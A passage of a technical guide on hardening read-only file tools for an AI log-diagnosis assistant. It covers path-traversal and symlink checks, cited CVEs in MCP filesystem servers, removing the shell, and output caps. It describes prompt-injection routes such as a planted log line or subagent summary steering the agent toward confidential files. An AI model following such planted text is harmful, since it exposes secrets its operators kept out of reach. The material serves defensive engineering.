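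Nine months later, CraftedSignal's *Argument Injection Vulnerability in git-mcp-server* (2026) reported the same kind of flaw in another server, where `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show` could write files.

### What "read-only" has to mean

Those Git tools show that a tool's purpose doesn't reliably indicate what it can do. A stricter definition is that a tool is read-only if no call to it, whatever the arguments, can change a file's content, name, location or permissions; create or delete anything; start a program of the model's choosing; or take data away from another program.

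The definition has to allow for reads that update a file's last-access time, which Linux may record. The Linux man page *open(2)* documents a flag that prevents the update, but only the file's owner or a privileged program may use it, and the import assistant has no reason to be either.

The clause about taking data away is there because some things in a directory look like files but behave differently. A named pipe, for example, passes data from one program to another. Suppose the import sends its warnings through a pipe in `/srv/app/logs` to a monitoring program. If the assistant called `read_file` on the pipe, the call might wait indefinitely for data. If a warning did arrive, the assistant could receive it instead of the monitoring program, and nobody would get an alert.

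Other entries represent hardware, and opening one can trigger an action on the device. A directory can also be an automount point, which connects to a remote server the first time a program uses it.

The tools can avoid most of this by reading regular files only, meaning files that simply store data on a disk. The check has to come before the file is open, because opening can itself cause the trouble. On Linux, a flag called `O_PATH` makes this possible, since it locates a file without opening it:

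```
probe = os.open(path, os.O_PATH)
if not stat.S_ISREG(os.fstat(probe).st_mode):
    raise Refused("Not a regular file")
fd = os.open(f"/proc/self/fd/{probe}", os.O_RDONLY)
```

The first line finds the file, the next two refuse anything that isn't a regular file, and the last opens the same file for reading. The code leaves out closing the files and checking that the path is in an allowed directory. The last line goes through `probe` instead of looking up the path again, so nobody can swap the file for a pipe between the check and the opening. `O_PATH` also avoids triggering an automount if the path leads to the automount point itself, but not if it leads to a file below it.

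`list_directory` can use a similar flag, `O_DIRECTORY`, which makes the open call fail unless the path is a directory. Linux developers added it because trying to open a pipe or tape drive as a directory could hang a program.

When ripgrep searches a directory, it chooses the files itself, so the harness doesn't check each one. The harness can instead collect the regular files first and pass ripgrep that list. A call can still hang on a regular file if the file is on a network disk that has stopped responding, and only a time limit helps with that.

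### Labels, code and accounts

A label is the weakest reason to call a tool read-only. MCP servers can mark a tool with `readOnlyHint`, and a harness may then skip the approval prompt. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a server can set this hint and still delete the user's files. Under the standard, harnesses should not trust such labels unless they trust the server, and should assume that a tool without labels can write and destroy. Labels are useful for deciding when to ask the user, but Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers to "keep your actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls."

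It is better if the tool contains no code that writes files. The engineer can check this by reading the code, which takes perhaps an hour for five small tools. But that check would have missed the problem with `git_diff`, which had no such code and overwrote files by passing an unchecked argument to Git. A library can cause a similar problem when an update adds a feature.

The most reliable safeguard is to run the tools under an account that can't write, because the operating system then blocks any attempt, whatever the tool's code does. The engineer could create an account called `import-reader` that can read the two directories but not change anything in them. An attempt to write through a flaw like the one in `git_diff` would then fail with a "permission denied" message.

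The tools have to run as a separate process under the new account, such as a small MCP server, because file functions inside the harness run with the harness's own rights, which are usually the engineer's. A faulty tool could still leave files in directories like `/tmp`, where most systems let any account write. The account should therefore be a second barrier behind tools that have no way to write. It's worth the trouble because a mistake in one won't usually break the other. The account can also be denied permission to read the password file.

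### Taking the shell away

None of this helps if the harness leaves the assistant a shell and merely tells it to prefer the file tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes experiments that withhold a tool instead, using the open-source agent platform OpenClaw. One agent reads incoming messages and has no tool for sending email. Its summaries are all that a second agent, which does have the tool, can see. The paper calls this restriction a "hard constraint" because no text in a message can make the first agent send email, whichever model it runs on.

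To remove the shell, the harness must leave it out of the tool definitions it sends to the model and reject calls to any tool not on its list, in case the model calls one that appeared in its training data.

A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones. In Claude Code, an engineer can define a subagent, a helper with its own context window, and give it only the tools named in its `tools` field. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a subagent with neither that field nor a list of forbidden tools inherits every tool available to subagents. Forbidding only the shell tool, Bash, can leave the subagent with other tools that run commands, such as PowerShell and Monitor. An engineer who permits only `Read`, `Glob` and `Grep` excludes those tools, and any that Anthropic adds later, without having to know about them.

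The subagent still sends a summary of its findings to the main agent, and that summary may include an instruction planted in the log. If the main agent has a shell, it could use it to carry out the instruction, so for the import assistant it's safer to remove the shell from the whole session.

### Errors the model can act on

When a command returns nothing, a person will usually wonder whether it worked. A model may instead treat the blank result as an answer, or keep trying variations until it has used up much of its context window. Both problems are easier to prevent if the tool returns a clear message describing what happened.

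Docker's *Filesystem Tool* documents useful messages for directory listings that show no entries. When Docker's agent lists an empty directory, the tool returns "Directory is empty" and the path. If ignore rules hide every entry, the message gives the number of hidden entries. Docker says this helps agents tell an empty directory from a failed tool, so that they don't retry with shell commands. An agent without a shell can't retry that way, but it can still waste calls on different spellings of the same path.

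A false "nothing found" is worse than a wasted call. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code reported `No files found` when its search program rejected the pattern as invalid, even if the text was there. Given that answer, an import assistant could tell the engineer that the log contains no database errors, and the engineer would look elsewhere for the cause. Ripgrep exits with code 1 when it finds no match and code 2 when something goes wrong, so the harness only has to pass on that distinction.

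For the import assistant, the messages might look like this:

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| Directory has no entries | Directory is empty: /srv/app/logs/archive |
| Path doesn't exist | Not found: /srv/app/logs/imports.log |
| Search finished without a match | No matches in 14 files searched |
| `start` is past the end | The file has 3,120 lines, so start=5000 is past the end |
| Path leads to a named pipe | Not a regular file: /srv/app/logs/alerts |
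| Path is not allowed | Refused: only /srv/app/logs and /srv/app/config are available |
| Number out of range | count must be between 1 and 500 |

Most of these messages suggest a change to the model's next call, such as a smaller `start`. The refusal lists the allowed directories so the model doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Its wording should be the same whether or not the forbidden file exists; otherwise the model could use refusals to map the rest of the server.

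### The file tools of Claude Code and Docker's agent

Both products already have tools close to these five, and an engineer may prefer to configure one of them instead of writing new code. As of October 2026, their documentation describes the following:

| | Claude Code | Docker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | `Read`, also for images, PDFs and notebooks | `read_file`, `read_multiple_files` |
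| List a directory | no tool; the model runs `ls` in the shell | `list_directory`, `directory_tree` |
| Search by name | `Glob` | no separate tool |
| Search by content | `Grep`, built on ripgrep | `search_files_content` |
| Tools that write | separate: `Edit`, `Write`, `NotebookEdit` | in the same toolset: `write_file`, `edit_file` and two for directories |
| Default reach | asks before reading outside the working directory (in manual mode) | anything the agent's process can reach |
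| Files that Git ignores | `Glob` finds them, `Grep` skips them | left out of listings and searches |

Claude Code is easier to make read-only because its reading tools are separate from its writing tools. However, removing its shell also removes its way of listing directories. `Glob` can mostly replace this, since the pattern `*` returns the files in a directory, but it can't show that a directory is empty.

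Docker's agent has better tools for exploring files, but its toolset also includes writing tools, and none of the four options listed for it removes them. One of those options runs a command of the developer's choice after each edit. An engineer who uses this toolset for the import assistant needs the harness to withhold the writing tools, and should run the agent under an account that can't write.

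The last row of the table matters more for the import assistant than for a coding agent. If Git ignores the logs, Claude Code's assistant can find `import.log` by name but get no results when it searches the directory for `ERROR`. To search the log, it has to pass the file's path to `Grep`. Docker's agent wouldn't see the log in a listing at all until the engineer set `ignore_vcs` to false.

### Testing that no call changes a file

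An engineer can test the tools on a disposable copy of the server's directories. The copy should include awkward cases, such as an empty directory, a named pipe, a symbolic link, a file with a space in its name and one whose name begins with a dash.

A script first records the path, type, size, owner, permissions and time of last change of every entry in the copy. For regular files, it also records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. It should leave out the time of last reading, which the tools may change. The script then calls the tools several thousand times and records everything again, and the test fails if the two records differ.

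Some of those calls should be ordinary, and others should use numbers just outside the limits, values of the wrong type, paths to special files and search text that looks like an option. MITRE recommends adding large numbers of randomly generated inputs (fuzzing), because developers rarely think of every odd value. For the named pipe, the test should also confirm that the call returns at once and that a line waiting in the pipe is still there afterwards.

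The Linux program `strace` logs every request another program makes to the operating system. Running the tools under it shows whether any call tried to open a file for writing, rename or delete one, or start a program other than ripgrep. Comparing the copy before and after the tools run would miss a file written outside it, which the flaw in `git_diff` allowed.

The engineer should run the whole test under an account that *can* write to the copy. Under `import-reader`, the operating system would block a faulty write, so the files would stay the same and the fault would go unnoticed. A separate, much shorter test checks the account by trying to create, change and delete a file as `import-reader`. Each attempt should fail.

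It's also worth running the test once on a deliberately faulty tool that appends a single character to a log, to make sure the test catches it. After that, the test can run automatically whenever the tools, their libraries or ripgrep change, because a new version may add an option or behaviour that nobody considered when writing the tools.

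## Keeping reads inside the allowed directories

The five tools accept any path that begins with `/`, so the harness must check whether a path leads into `/srv/app/logs` or `/srv/app/config` before it opens anything. A one-line check will probably be wrong, because several paths can lead to the same file and a path that starts in an allowed directory can end outside it. The versions of the check below fix one error at a time and, for brevity, cover only the log directory.

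### Building the check

The simplest version compares text:

```
allowed = path.startswith("/srv/app/logs")
```

This accepts `/srv/app/logs/import.log` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. But it also accepts `/srv/app/logs-private/april.log`, one of the confidential logs, because that path also begins with `/srv/app/logs`.

A check that only compares the start of a path with the allowed directory accepts `/srv/app/logs/../../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` means the directory above, so this path goes up three levels to the root of the file system and then down to the list of user accounts. Python's `os.path.normpath` resolves these steps and returns `/etc/passwd`, which the comparison then refuses. Refusing every path with two dots in a row would be simpler, but it would block a file named `import..old.log`. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* functions for Python servers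 treat `..` as a step up only when it is a whole path component.

Working out the `..` steps does nothing about `logs-private`. To keep that directory out, the harness has to compare whole components, meaning the names between the slashes:

```
clean = PurePosixPath(os.path.normpath(path))
allowed = clean.is_relative_to("/srv/app/logs")
```

The harness refuses the confidential path because its third component is `logs-private`, not `logs`. Some developers instead add a slash to the end of the allowed name and keep comparing the paths as text. That works for files, but the assistant then can't list `/srv/app/logs` itself, because that path doesn't end in a slash.

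Symbolic links get past this version. Suppose an administrator once put a link named `old` in `/srv/app/logs`, pointing to `/srv/app/logs-private`. Every component of `/srv/app/logs/old/april.log` looks right, and the path still leads to a confidential log. The harness therefore has to find out where a path really ends before comparing it:

```
LOGS = Path("/srv/app/logs").resolve()

real = Path(path).resolve()
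allowed = real.is_relative_to(LOGS)
```

`resolve` follows every link and returns the actual location. The code also resolves the allowed directory, because if `/srv/app` were a link to another disk, no resolved path would begin with `/srv/app/logs` and the harness would refuse every read.

The code no longer calls `normpath`, because it can change which file a path refers to. For example, `normpath` shortens `/srv/app/logs/old/../import.log` to `/srv/app/logs/import.log`. But `old` is a link to `/srv/app/logs-private`, and Linux follows the link before going up one level, so it reaches `/srv/app/import.log`. `resolve` takes the steps in the same order as Linux. Windows shortens the text first, as Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, which describes the Go language's new functions for opening files safely.

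A tool that takes paths relative to its directory also has to handle absolute paths. When Python joins `/srv/app/logs` to a path that begins with `/`, it discards `/srv/app/logs` and keeps only the second path. Model Context Protocol's `safe_join` function rejects such paths before joining. It resolves and compares other paths much as the code above does.

The harness must open exactly the path it checked. In some OpenClaw tools the two could differ, so absolute paths with an `@` in front bypassed the check, according to GitLab's *GHSA-27cr-4p5m-74rj* (2026). A zero byte inside a path can cause a similar problem, because Python treats it as an ordinary character while the operating system treats it as the end of the path. `safe_join` also refuses paths that contain a zero byte.

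### The same mistakes in published servers

Two of these errors were in the reference MCP filesystem server, which is meant to be an example for developers. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the `logs-private` error, in which the server gave access to files outside an allowed directory if their paths began with that directory's name. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers access through symbolic links.

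| | CVE-2025-53110 | CVE-2025-53109 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | compared the beginnings of paths as text | let symbolic links lead outside |
| Affected versions | up to 0.6.2, and from 2025.1.14 to before 2025.7.1 | the same |
| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | 7.3, high | 7.3, high |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 9.6, critical | 9.6, critical |
| Fixed in | 2025.7.1 | 2025.7.1 |

The version ranges come from GitHub's advisories, as reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025). The records differ on whether 0.6.3 or 0.6.4 was the first safe version under the old numbering, so for anyone still using one of those versions, upgrading to 2025.7.1 or later is the safer choice.

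CVSS, the usual scale for rating software flaws, runs to 10. The higher scores come from GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), which use an older version of the scale. The 7.3 rating reflects that an attack depends on particular conditions, such as a neighbouring directory with a colliding name. The import server has such a directory, so that condition gives it little protection.

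Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and the fix came out on 1 July. His account, *EscapeRoute*, shows that the server resolved symbolic links and correctly raised an error when one led outside the allowed directories. But the code that caught this error was written for files that don't exist yet, so it checked only the folder containing the link. That folder was allowed, so the server went ahead with the request.

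Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes how a second researcher independently found the problem with the text comparison during a quick review of the source code. In its example, a user who allows `/mnt/finance/data` also gives the model access to `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. The researcher reported the problem on 1 June 2025, when Anthropic was already tracking it.

A read-only tool doesn't need the code that undid the link check, because it can report a missing file as missing. A tool that writes has to accept paths to files it is about to create, and those paths are hard to resolve because the files don't exist yet. OpenClaw got this case wrong as well. If a link inside the permitted workspace pointed to a missing file outside it, a first write could pass the check and create that file, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32055* (2026).

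Path checks have continued to fail in 2026. The security firm Cyata found three flaws in the reference Git server, mcp-server-git, including a path validation bypass. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the flaws affect all default deployments released before 18 December 2025.

Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, examined a small MCP server that is meant to limit access to named directories. The server refused to read a file through a link that led outside those directories, but when Eve searched the directory containing the link, it returned the text of the same file. The server checked paths correctly but only once per call, so a search checked the starting directory and then followed any links below it. Eve, which describes itself as an automated security researcher, tested this on a running copy in September, and the maintainer had not replied when the report came out.

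Two of the import assistant's tools, `search_text` and `find_files`, go through directories by themselves. Both should apply the check that `read_file` uses to every entry. Eve found that the current reference server and two other filesystem servers do this.

### The gap between checking and opening

With the corrected check, the harness looks up each path twice, first when `resolve` finds the real location and again when the open call runs. If, between the two lookups, someone replaces a directory in the path with a symbolic link, the harness checks one file and opens another. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Model Context Protocol warns that `safe_join` has the same gap.

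The import assistant can't exploit the gap alone, because none of its tools creates a link. Someone else would need write access to `/srv/app/logs` and would have to make the swap at the right moment, although they could try again at every read. Neil considers checking paths beforehand sufficient when attackers can't access the local file system. He adds that they can get access in less obvious ways, for instance by supplying an archive that contains a symbolic link. An import that unpacks customers' zip files under `/srv/app/logs` would let attackers do this. The check would catch a link that was already there, but not one that appeared just afterwards.

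For the import server I would call this a small risk, but removing it takes only a few lines. The harness opens `/srv/app/logs` once, when it starts, and keeps a handle, which is a reference to the open directory. The handle refers to the same directory even if someone renames it. From then on, the harness asks the operating system for files relative to the handle, on the condition that the lookup never leaves the directory. Linux has had a system call for this since version 5.6. It is called `openat2`, and its manual page, *openat2(2)*, documents the condition as a flag named `RESOLVE_BENEATH`:

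```
LOGS = os.open("/srv/app/logs", os.O_PATH | os.O_DIRECTORY)

rest = PurePosixPath(path).relative_to("/srv/app/logs")
probe = openat2(LOGS, rest, os.O_PATH,
                RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
```

The engineer has to write the short `openat2` function used in this code, because according to the manual the standard C library has no wrapper for the call. `relative_to` removes the directory's name from the path and raises an error if the path doesn't begin with it. `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` refuses certain link-like entries, mostly in Linux's `/proc` directory, that can lead straight to files elsewhere. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently refuses them too, but the manual recommends setting both flags because that may change.

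Linux follows the path one component at a time and stops with an error if a step would leave the directory. Otherwise it returns the file it reached. The check and the opening are now one operation, so nothing can change between them. `probe` replaces the variable of the same name in the earlier code for refusing pipes and devices, and the rest of that code is unchanged. After this point the harness should use only the open file and never go back to the path, as is also recommended in Snyk's *Safe Path Handling*.

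Comparing paths as text is now much less dangerous. If a developer brought back `startswith` and cut off the first thirteen characters of the path, Linux would look for the confidential log as `-private/april.log` inside `/srv/app/logs` and find nothing.

Two of the possible errors need handling. `EXDEV` means the path would leave the directory, and the harness should return its ordinary refusal. Linux stops at the boundary without checking what is beyond it, so the refusal doesn't reveal to the model whether the forbidden file exists. `EAGAIN` means Linux couldn't rule out an escape through `..`, perhaps because something was moving directories at the time. The harness can retry once or twice before giving up.

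`RESOLVE_BENEATH` blocks every symbolic link whose target is an absolute path, even one that leads back inside the allowed directory. The assistant can open `latest.log` if it points to `import.log`, but not if it points to `/srv/app/logs/import.log`. The engineer may have to recreate a few links with relative targets, or decide that the assistant can do without them.

Not every system offers an equivalent. FreeBSD 13 has one, which replaced an earlier flag that was "effectively insecure" because of a bug, according to the Linux manual. macOS has a stricter flag, `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, which a design proposal for Go describes as disabling symbolic links altogether. Go has provided a portable version, `os.Root`, since version 1.24, but Neil warns that it is open to the race when it runs on Node.js, which lacks the functions needed to open a file relative to a handle. The reference filesystem server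 is a Node.js program, so it can't prevent the race this way with Node's own file functions.

Ripgrep would reintroduce the gap because it opens files by name. If the engineer needs its speed, the harness can open each file itself and pass the contents to ripgrep as standard input, but starting ripgrep once per file loses some of that speed.

### Hard links, mounts and Windows names

A file can have more than one name. Each name is a hard link to the file and doesn't point to any other name, so resolving one path doesn't reveal the others. If `/srv/app/logs/notes.txt` is a second name for a confidential log, it will pass any path check because the path is inside the allowed directory.

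OpenClaw's option to confine an agent to its workspace had this weakness in all versions before 2026.2.25, and GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) rates its severity as 8.1 (high). According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512*, the fix was to refuse files with hard links. On Linux the harness can do the same by refusing any file for which `os.fstat(probe).st_nlink` is greater than 1. This will block some harmless files, because some backup programs use hard links to save space. Hard links can't cross file systems, so an engineer who keeps the logs on a separate partition only has to worry about files on that partition.

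An administrator can also make a directory appear in a second place by mounting it there. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and Go's `os.Root` both allow paths through such mounts. Neil's reason is that only an administrator can create one, so an ordinary user can't use it to lead the agent outside the allowed directory. But an administrator might mount a backup disk under `/srv/app/logs` and forget that an agent reads there. With the `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag, Linux refuses any path that crosses into another mount. Reads still work if `/srv/app/logs` is itself a mounted disk, because the directory handle is already on that disk.

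On Windows, a check for symbolic links can miss junctions, as happened to the developer who lost 48,218 live files. After opening a file, the harness has to get the file's final location from Windows and check that it is inside an allowed directory. Windows also drops dots and spaces at the end of a name and reserves names such as `NUL` and `COM1` for devices. An engineer who needs the tools on Windows would do better to use `os.Root`, which rejects the device names, than to write a separate check for each of these rules.

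Windows and macOS normally ignore case in file names, so a request for `.ENV` opens `.env`. This is mostly a nuisance for an allowlist, since a request for `/srv/app/LOGS/import.log` doesn't match the allowed directory `/srv/app/logs` and the assistant has to correct the capitalization. It is a security hole for a rule that forbids `.env`, because a request for `.ENV` doesn't match the rule but still opens the file. Most Linux directories are case-sensitive, but one shared from a Windows machine may not be.

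### Which directories to allow

The check enforces whatever list of directories the engineer writes, even if it allows too much. Allowing a whole home directory is convenient but almost always too broad. It tends to contain private keys for logging in to other machines, access tokens for cloud services, browser data and a history of typed commands, none of which an agent needs to diagnose a failed import.

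The root of a code repository seems a more reasonable boundary, and some products use it. The file tools of GitLab's agents, for example, work on the project's repository, skip whatever its `.gitignore` file excludes, and follow links only if they stay inside the repository. That suits a coding agent, but developers write `.gitignore` to keep files out of version control, not to protect secrets. It often excludes logs, which the import assistant needs, and it doesn't hide a password that someone committed by mistake. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* says that the agents' shell commands can still reach the excluded files.

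On the import server, two entries are better than a single entry for `/srv/app`, which would include `logs-private`. The engineer should start from the questions the assistant has to answer and allow the lowest-level directories that contain the answers. If the assistant needs only two files from `/srv/app/config`, the list can name those files instead of the directory.

An agent that can read a directory can also read any file added there later. If an administrator puts a database dump in `/srv/app/logs` for an afternoon, the agent can read it, and the administrator probably hasn't thought of that. The engineer should tell the server's administrators which directories the agent can read.

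### Keeping the password file out

An exclusion rule that forbids files named `.env` can protect `/srv/app/config/.env`, but only if every tool that returns file contents applies it. Otherwise, the assistant could search `/srv/app/config` for `password` and get the matching lines from the file it isn't allowed to read.

Exclusion rules are weak because whoever writes them has to anticipate every name. A rule that excludes `.env` doesn't cover the `.env.old` copy that a careful administrator saves before editing the file. If `/srv/app/config` contains a `.git` directory, the configuration file inside it may also hold an access token. An omission from an exclusion list lets the assistant read a secret, probably without anyone noticing, whereas an omission from an allowlist causes a refusal that the engineer hears about.

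A rule against reading a file can fail, even if it names that file, when the agent reaches the file through a symbolic link. Claude Code did not strictly enforce its users' rules in this case before version 2.1.7, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). GitHub rated the flaw's severity 2.3, or low, which seems too low for a user whose forbidden file held production passwords.

The harness can make the rule more reliable by comparing files instead of names. Linux identifies each file by a device number and a number within that device, and `os.fstat(probe)` returns both. If they match those of `.env`, the harness refuses the read, regardless of any links or capitalization in the path. It should look up the numbers for `.env` on every call, because many editors save changes by creating a new file. A copy such as `.env.old` is a different file, so this check doesn't block it.

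Moving the secrets is better. The engineer can create `/srv/app/secrets`, put the password file there and change the import's settings to match. The file then needs no rule of its own because it is outside both allowed directories. People usually put copies of a file next to the original, so future copies will be out of reach as well.

If a program has to read its passwords from a fixed place, the engineer can instead deny the `import-reader` account permission to read `.env`, which works whatever name the path uses. The exclusion rule is still worth keeping as well, mainly because it can return a clearer message: `Refused: .env holds secrets and is not available`.

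The assistant can still see that `.env` exists and when it last changed. I would leave that visible. If someone changed the file an hour before the import failed to log in, the assistant can tell the engineer about the change without seeing a password.

### Who may widen the list

Suppose the import's log shows a database error, and the database's logs are in `/var/log/postgresql`, which isn't an allowed directory. The assistant can't read those logs, and it should say so in its answer. The engineer can then allow the directory and ask again.

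The model must not be able to add the directory, through a tool or otherwise. An attacker could plant a log line that gives `/srv/app/logs-private` as the location of the full error, and it would look much like the genuine pointer to the database. If the harness allows directories to be added during a session, it should require the engineer's approval, show the resolved location instead of the path the model wrote, and remove the added directory from the allowed list when the session ends.

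MCP's Roots feature lets a harness tell a server which directories matter for the current work. Model Context Protocol describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and the protocol doesn't require servers to stay within them. The reference filesystem server does use them as its limit. If the harness sends roots, they completely replace the directories that the engineer named when starting the server, so an engineer who relies on those startup directories should check what the harness sends.

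The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol deprecates Roots, although the feature will stay in the specification for at least a year. The protocol's *Deprecated features* tells Python developers to take paths as ordinary tool arguments or resource addresses instead. This works for choosing a file to read, but it would be a serious mistake for the allowlist, because the model writes the tool arguments and would be setting its own limits. The allowlist belongs in server configuration, the protocol's other suggested replacement, in a file that the agent's account can't change.

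### Paths to test

The engineer can add these cases to the disposable copy of the server's directories, with harmless text in place of the real secrets. The expected results assume Linux and `openat2` with all three flags, plus the rules for hard links and `.env`. A separate test should swap a directory for a symbolic link and back in a tight loop while the tools read through it, and confirm that they never return text from outside the allowed directories.

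| Path or call | What it tests | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/app/logs/import.log` | ordinary file | contents |
| `/srv/app/logs` | the allowed directory itself | listing |
| `/srv/app/logs-private/april.log` | name that begins like an allowed one | refused |
| `/srv/app/logs/archive/../import.log` | `..` that stays inside | contents |
| `/srv/app/logs/../../../etc/passwd` | `..` that leaves | refused |
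| `/srv/app/logs/../config/import.ini` | `..` from one allowed directory into the other | refused; the direct path works |
| `/srv/app/logs/latest.log`, a link to `import.log` | relative link that stays inside | contents |
| `/srv/app/logs/today.log`, a link to `/srv/app/logs/import.log` | absolute link that leads back inside | refused |
| `/srv/app/logs/old/april.log`, where `old` is a link to `../logs-private` | link that leads outside | refused |
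| `search_text` on `/srv/app/logs` for a phrase found only in `april.log` | links met during a search | no matches |
| `/srv/app/logs/gone.log`, a link to a missing file outside | whether refusals reveal what exists | refused, with the usual wording |
| `/srv/app/logs/notes.txt`, a second name for `april.log` | hard link | refused |
| `/srv/app/logs/backup/a.log`, where `backup` is a mounted directory | mount | refused |
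| `/srv/app/logs/import.log` followed by a zero byte and `.txt` | zero byte | refused |
| `/srv/app/config/.env` | excluded file | refused, with its own message |
| `/srv/app/config/.ENV` | capital letters | not found; refused if the file system ignores case |
| `search_text` on `/srv/app/config` for a word found only in `.env` | exclusion during a search | no matches |

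## Limiting how much a call returns

The path check controls which files the assistant may read, but not how much text each call returns. An import that repeats a warning for every record can write gigabytes to `/srv/app/logs` in one night, and a `read_file` call without limits would try to return all of it. An output cap prevents this, but a badly designed one can mislead the assistant about why the import failed.

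### What an oversized result does

A result larger than the context window makes the next request impossible. If the result only fills most of the window, the harness has to shorten the history and may drop the engineer's instructions, which happened in 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The agent may also follow the remaining instructions less closely. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents on environment descriptions that grow from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and its examples of failure include weaker instruction following and hallucination.

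The harness can also run out of memory before the model receives anything, for example if the import writes a whole batch of records to the log as a single 3 GB line. Claude Code used to load the requested range into memory before rejecting it as too long, so an extremely long line could exhaust the memory. Since version 2.1.208, it stops reading once the selected lines can't fit, according to Anthropic.

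Outsiders wrote the rejected records in the log, so each one that a call returns gives an attacker another chance to influence the model. A cap reduces the amount of such text, but any useful cap is still large enough to let through a one-sentence planted instruction or a password.

### How the tokens add up

A common rule of thumb is four characters per token, which *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses to shorten prompts for small models. By that rule, a cap of 2,000 lines with 2,000 characters each still allows 4 million characters, or about 1 million tokens. Logs full of numbers and identifiers may use more tokens for the same length, so it's worth leaving a margin.

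Smaller results add up too, because the harness sends the history again with every request. If each call adds *c* tokens, the request after the first call contains *c* tokens of results, the next one 2*c*, and so on. After *N* calls, the model has processed this many tokens of results:

```
c + 2c + 3c + ... + Nc = cN(N + 1)/2
```

With *c* = 10,000 and *N* = 20, the total is 2.1 million tokens, although the tools returned only 200,000. With *c* = 2,000, the total is 420,000.

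A smaller cap helps only if the assistant ends up reading less, although the formula seems to favour the smallest cap possible. Suppose the assistant needs 40,000 tokens of log whatever the cap is. The model processes 100,000 tokens if the log arrives in four results of 10,000 tokens, but 1.62 million if it arrives in eighty results of 500. A good cap is large enough that one or two calls answer a typical question.

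Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider keeps its processed form of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins the same way. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, cite price lists on which a cached input token costs between 0.025 and 0.1 times as much as an uncached one. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the twenty results of 10,000 tokens add 200,000 tokens at full price when they first appear and 1.9 million at a tenth of that price, which together cost as much as 390,000 uncached tokens. Twenty results of 2,000 tokens cost as much as 78,000 uncached tokens, so the smaller cap still cuts this part of the bill by four fifths. Caching doesn't free any space in the context window.

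Caching also makes it expensive to shorten a result later. The cache is valid only up to the first change in the prompt, so removing an old result means paying the full price again for everything after it. Suppose the harness removes *B* tokens that have *S* tokens after them, *R* requests are still to come, and a cached token costs a fraction *r* of an uncached one. The removal saves money only if

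```
R × r × B > (1 − r) × S
```

In the paper's example, *r* is 0.1 and the harness removes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 more after them. The removal breaks even after 45 further requests, and few diagnoses of a failed import will need that many.

Yang, Dong and colleagues tested this on coding agents by hiding all but the ten latest tool outputs. This reduced costs by 19–36% without a cache discount, but raised them by 38–116% when cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. An earlier paper, *The Complexity Trap* (2025), had found that hiding outputs was cheaper than having a model summarize the history, and about as successful. Agents using one model solved 54.8% of tasks with hidden outputs and 53.8% with summaries. Hiding outputs may well still be about as successful as summarizing, but whether it saves money depends on the provider's prices.

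An output cap avoids the problem because the excess text never enters the prompt, but the average saving may be modest. *TurnCost* (2026) found that shortening nearly every tool output saved 11–19%, while shortening only the large ones saved little or nothing. Plain truncation cost about the same as having another model shorten the text. A cap of several thousand tokens therefore mainly protects against an occasional enormous result.

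### Five separate limits

A limit on lines doesn't stop a 3 GB line, and a limit on the size of the result doesn't stop a search that reads the whole disk and finds nothing. The tools need a separate limit for each of these quantities:

| Limit on one call | Starting value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes read from disk | 200 MB | a search for a word that never occurs reads every log in full |
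| Entries visited | 10,000 | a search works through millions of tiny files |
| Matches returned | 50 by default, at most 100 | a search for `import` returns most of the log |
| Length of one line | 500 characters | a huge record counts as one line or one match |
| Characters returned | 24,000, about 6,000 tokens | results within the other limits add up to too much |

The values suit a log whose lines average 120 characters, so 24,000 characters hold about 200 lines. The last limit is necessary because the others multiply: `read_file` accepts a `count` of up to 500, and 500 lines of 500 characters are about 62,500 tokens. The harness should also apply that limit to every result and error message it sends to the model, in case a tool has a bug.

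Limits on bytes and entries also make most calls finish sooner, but a call that hangs because a disk has stopped responding needs a time limit.

### Stopping at the limit

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to read the whole file and trim the result. The `read_file` tool in version 0.5.0 of ironclaw, an open-source personal assistant, works similarly. It loads the file, splits it into lines and picks out the ones the model requested. To protect memory, it rejects files over 1 MB. The error message says to read part of the file with `offset` and `limit`, but the size check runs before those are applied, so the tool can't read even one line of a 2 MB log.

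It's better to stop reading when a limit is reached. In this version, `f` is the open file in binary mode:

```
def read_page(f, start, count):
    shown, used, disk, number, new_line = [], 0, 0, 0, True
    while piece := f.readline(4096):
        disk += len(piece)
        if disk > MAX_DISK:
            return shown, "disk limit"
        if new_line:
            number += 1
            if number == start + count:
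                return shown, "more lines"
            if number >= start:
                text = piece[:MAX_LINE].decode(errors="replace")
                if used + len(text) > MAX_CHARS:
                    return shown, "size limit"
                shown.append((number, text))
                used += len(text)
        new_line = piece.endswith(b"\n")
    return shown, "end of file"
```

`readline(4096)` returns at most 4,096 bytes, even if the line is longer. The code keeps the beginning of a long line and skips the rest, so a 3 GB line never takes up more than a few kilobytes of memory. Whenever the code stops, it also returns the reason, which the harness needs to write an accurate notice.

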